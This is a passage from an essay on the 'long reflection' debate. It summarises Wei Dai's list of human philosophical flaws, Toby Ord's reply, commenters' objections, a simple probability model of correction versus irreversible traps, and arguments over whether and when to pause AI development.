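5. People badly want things such as power and rank, which one person can gain only at another's expense, and they hardly ever discuss this when they plan for the long-term future.
6. Flattery, infatuation, hero worship and plausible arguments easily lead them astray.
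7. They don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to fix many of the other flaws even in principle.
8. They underestimate how flawed they are and how the problems connect, so they put too much faith in partial solutions, such as making AI obedient or helping the right people win the race to build it.

Dai chose flaws that he expects to be hard to fix even with AI's help or with more intelligent humans. He left out others, such as the average person's ignorance of important issues.

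One commenter thought the list mixed up several kinds of problem. The commenter sees morality as the rules that helped tribes survive and moral theories as rough summaries of those rules, so it is no great failure if none of the theories works perfectly. Philosophers' low status may even be useful, on this view, since a society that honoured reflection most might get little done. The commenter also thought FTX looked more like fraud than philosophical overconfidence, which is a fair point. The objection about morality weakens Dai's case less, because the commenter accepts that some philosophical questions remain open and that people should identify the ones they must answer before doing anything irreversible, while expecting those to be few.

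Dai's hope rests mainly on history. Over a very long time, people seem to have made progress on these flaws, though nobody can explain how. If people preserve the conditions in which this progress happened, and give nobody the power to end it permanently, it may continue until they can justify reshaping the universe as they wish.

Another commenter thought technology and incentives explained the progress. Public figures now suffer when television shows them behaving badly, and machines have made slavery less useful to the rich, but the treatment of farm animals suggests to the commenter that people themselves have changed little. This explains changes in behaviour better than it explains the discovery of counterfactual mugging, from which nobody stood to gain much. But it does expose a weakness in Dai's plan, because people who don't know what caused the progress don't know which conditions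 to preserve. If the causes were technology and incentives, AI could change both.

### Ord's reply

Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with Dai so much that he didn't see their ideas as alternatives. He too bases his hope on the messy process of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion that has improved morality over the last three thousand years, often while very few people were free to think about such things. He wants that process to continue but would be wary of giving it a formal structure, because that could make it easier to get stuck. Unlike Dai, he explicitly includes scientific work on what is possible and what each course of action would rule out. He was sympathetic to Dai's list, most of which he hadn't explicitly considered when he wrote the book, but wasn't sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful claim.

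Dai asked whether the long reflection was meant to come before or after superintelligent AI. Ord said before, and thought MacAskill had meant the same. MacAskill's 2018 interviews don't fit this very well, since in one he describes people vastly more intelligent than us and in the other a society in which AI runs the economy. Ord would rather have many narrower and safer tools, such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica. He would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people were sure the risk was low, had found a safer version or had established that the risk was unavoidable.

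Ord and Dai disagree mainly about order. Ord would have people make themselves secure before they reflect. Dai thinks people can't be secure until the correction is largely finished, because even if they removed every other danger, they might drift towards a wrong answer and become unable to leave it, or stop early because they were collectively too sure of themselves. Ord accepts that such traps might exist but expects them to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He thinks that if people remove the traps and allow enough time, they should reach the right answer. Ideally he would allow thousands of years, and he calculates that people could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of the future.

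A toy model makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose that in each century people have a chance $a$ of reaching a right answer and a chance $q$ of falling into a trap they can't escape, and that otherwise they carry on. The chance $P$ that the process ends well satisfies

$$P = a + (1 - a - q)\,P, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{a}{a+q}$$

If $a$ is 2% and $q$ is 1%, $P$ is about 67%. Doing everything at half the speed would halve both chances and leave $P$ at 67%. To raise $P$ to 95% with $a$ still at 2%, people would have to cut the risk of a trap to about 0.1% per century. Delay therefore helps only if it makes traps rarer relative to progress. Ord has some reason to think it would, because slower change gives people longer to notice that something is wrong. But Dai worries about traps that people wouldn't recognise however long they looked.

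Part of the dispute is about what "existential risk" means. If it includes settling on a wrong answer forever, people aren't secure until they can be trusted not to do that, so Dai is right by Ord's definition. But Ord's sequence still makes sense for dangers such as an engineered pandemic, which could end the process before anyone had corrected many mistakes.

One commenter proposed the simpler target of preventing only the few changes that nobody could undo. The commenter argued that people will correct themselves by default as long as their mistakes are small and slow enough to survive. Nobody would then have to decide when humans have become good enough. When somebody asked how we would know that humans were safe, the most concrete suggestion was a mathematical model of the tension between technology and culture, tested against history. The questioner had expected the answer to be "never"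 and called the plan a non-starter. The process of correction would give no signal that it had finished, as with a machine that may always revise its output.

### Where reflection leads

More time may not lead to a right answer if the result depends on how people spend it. A commenter on Dai's post imagined someone who plans to solve ethics by first learning a great many facts. As in Dai's three-part model, the order could affect their conclusions. Even with a perfect memory, they might reach different ones depending on whether they began with world history, Western philosophy, Eastern philosophy or LessWrong.

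The commenter also doubted that people can tell in advance what they will value in unfamiliar circumstances. A teenager may be sure she wants to be a doctor, train for more than ten years, and discover in her first month at work that she hates it. She can still change careers, but if people filled the universe with the simplest possible happy matter and turned their own bodies into it, nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

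Someone else replied that if he reflected in a way he endorsed, he would regard the result as his true values. The first commenter answered with an analogy in which you spend a century trying to factor an enormous number and find only 2 and 7. A stranger then tells you another factor, and you check it and find that your best guess was wrong. Later, the stranger hypnotises you into believing that the number is 2 × 2. A good process should let you accept the first kind of help and reject the second. The other participant objected that a number has the same factors however you look for them, whereas in his view reflection produces your true values rather than discovering them. He is right about that difference, but even he would presumably not want hypnosis to choose his values. He also admitted that he didn't know which process he would endorse.

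A slow process can preserve errors too. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and deeply committed to ethics but still defended slavery. The commenter who raised the problem of order suggested some safeguards. Many people with different blind spots should deliberate together, and nobody should pursue any theory of value to its limit. Society could start with changes that nearly everyone supports, such as ending poverty. More controversially, the commenter suggested using the values of 2026 as a permanent check, so that a future society could not adopt something that people today would hate. The commenter conceded that earlier civilisations that did this might have made wives' obedience to their husbands permanent.

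One participant distinguished between wanting something, enjoying it and approving of it afterwards, and asked whether reflection could ever settle which matters most. Dai thought that it might, but that people probably won't know until they have done a lot more philosophy. He wants them to find out before they make irreversible choices based on what they think they value. This is a good argument for delaying those choices, and it doesn't assume that the question has an answer.

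### Getting everyone to wait

People may be unable to begin a long reflection without first making the choices they meant to postpone. Stocker raised this objection in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), and the economist Robin Hanson pressed it a year later. Reducing existential risk to almost zero would probably require large, irreversible decisions about world government, the enhancement of human minds and the settlement of space. For example, a body strong enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous technology for ten thousand years might also be strong enough to stay in power for that long. If people made themselves much more intelligent before the debate began, the enhancement might change what they cared about.

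This is a strong objection to a sharp division into phases, and Ord now accepts that the idea of removing every trap before reflecting is a simplification. But some irreversible choices are much larger than others. A treaty limiting AI training could lapse or be amended, while people could not recall probes already on their way to other galaxies.

Waiting also requires cooperation. The critic of Dai's list of eight flaws thought it left out the most important one, poor coordination, because people who can't coordinate over decades can't contain the risks or carry out a correction. Dai had mentioned it only in a closing aside, as one of the problems his list ignored. Another commenter suggested that supporters of a pause describe the world in which it would happen. For instance, they might promise that people would keep using existing AI to find cures and raise living standards while frontier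 development stopped.

David Dalrymple (davidad), who used to work mainly on mathematical guarantees of AI safety, has given up on global coordination. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he expects both rogue and well-behaved AIs to exist in large numbers. He hopes that, without a worldwide agreement, the good ones will recognise a shared idea of goodness, prove things to one another and form a coalition for defence. His plan requires good AIs to agree about what is good, which is one of the questions the long reflection was supposed to leave open.

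If there is no pause, Dai would look for AI that gives good strategic advice, which he thinks may then matter even more than philosophical competence. Someone with a billion dollars to spend could ask such an AI what questions they should be asking it. They would still have to decide how much to trust the answer, and then persuade governments and the public to trust it too.

### Too large a goal?

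In a LessWrong discussion in July 2026, one participant argued that solving metaphilosophy is either impossible or, in most cases, something only superintelligent AI could do, and that researchers should therefore work on something much narrower than a perfect standard of truth for everything. The participant feared that people would otherwise set themselves an unsolvable problem, then use the lack of a solution to justify policies with very large downsides, such as a pause, without showing why the problem had to be solved.

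The critic's alternative relies heavily on politics and bargaining. People who disagree about values can trade, each giving up what matters less to them. The critic guessed that philosophy and politics together could secure 80 or 90% of the future's value far more easily than all of it. In 2018, MacAskill considered a similar scheme, in which each of ten billion people receives about a thousand galaxies and may then trade. He thought the result would be pretty good but perhaps not the best, because if there is a correct moral view, many of the owners might not reach it.

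Another participant defended the research despite reservations about Dai's approach, replying that research on AI's future should be a mixed portfolio. Most people should work on problems that look tractable, but a few should consider the possibility that everyone has misunderstood the situation, and hardly anyone was doing this. The defender asked whether even one full-time researcher would be too many, and argued that narrowing the goal too early would push researchers back into the strategies they wanted an alternative to. The critic largely accepted the case for a portfolio but thought Forethought was already doing some of this work, which the defender denied. The defender also disliked the word "metaphilosophy", because it makes listeners think of a type of person they try to avoid, and suggested "rigorous epistemology" or "taking responsibility" instead.

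The critic is right that "solve metaphilosophy" gives a researcher little practical guidance. But there are narrower projects whose success people can judge, such as finding out why longer reasoning hardly improved models' judgment of arguments. The worry about pauses applies mainly to the stronger claim that AI development must stop until somebody has solved metaphilosophy, because nobody can say how long that would take. It has less force against a small research programme, which costs little and doesn't need a pause.

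### What a pause would be for

Dai wants a long pause, perhaps of several decades, though metaphilosophy is only part of his case. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he says that without a pause, people probably won't reduce every serious risk to an acceptable level, even leaving aside AI takeover. People may need to understand consciousness to treat AIs well. Advanced AI may also favour the concentration of power in ways that no policy can fix, and defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy.

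Some people who share Dai's concern would rather wait before pausing. One participant in an EA Forum discussion thought a pause would do far more good, plausibly ten times more, once AI was capable enough to help with the problems. Dai asked why there could be only one pause, since an early one would create institutions and a precedent that made a later one easier. He also fears that waiting would widen the gap between technical and philosophical progress, and that AI might even slow philosophy down.

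If the tenfold estimate is right, an early pause is worth having unless it reduces the chance of an equally long later pause by more than ten percentage points. Dai expects it to raise that chance. It could instead lower it if voters and governments have the patience for only one pause, and there is no precedent to judge by.

During a pause, Dai would have people try to solve metaphilosophy, or at least find other ways to improve AI's philosophical competence and moral reasoning. He would also like AI companies to consider building AIs that want to do what is right but are unsure what that is, though researchers would need to make such AIs safer for humans. Society could also subsidise intelligence enhancement, such as embryo selection, for everyone who wanted it, so that more people could meaningfully help decide what happens next, whether that is resuming AI development or something else.
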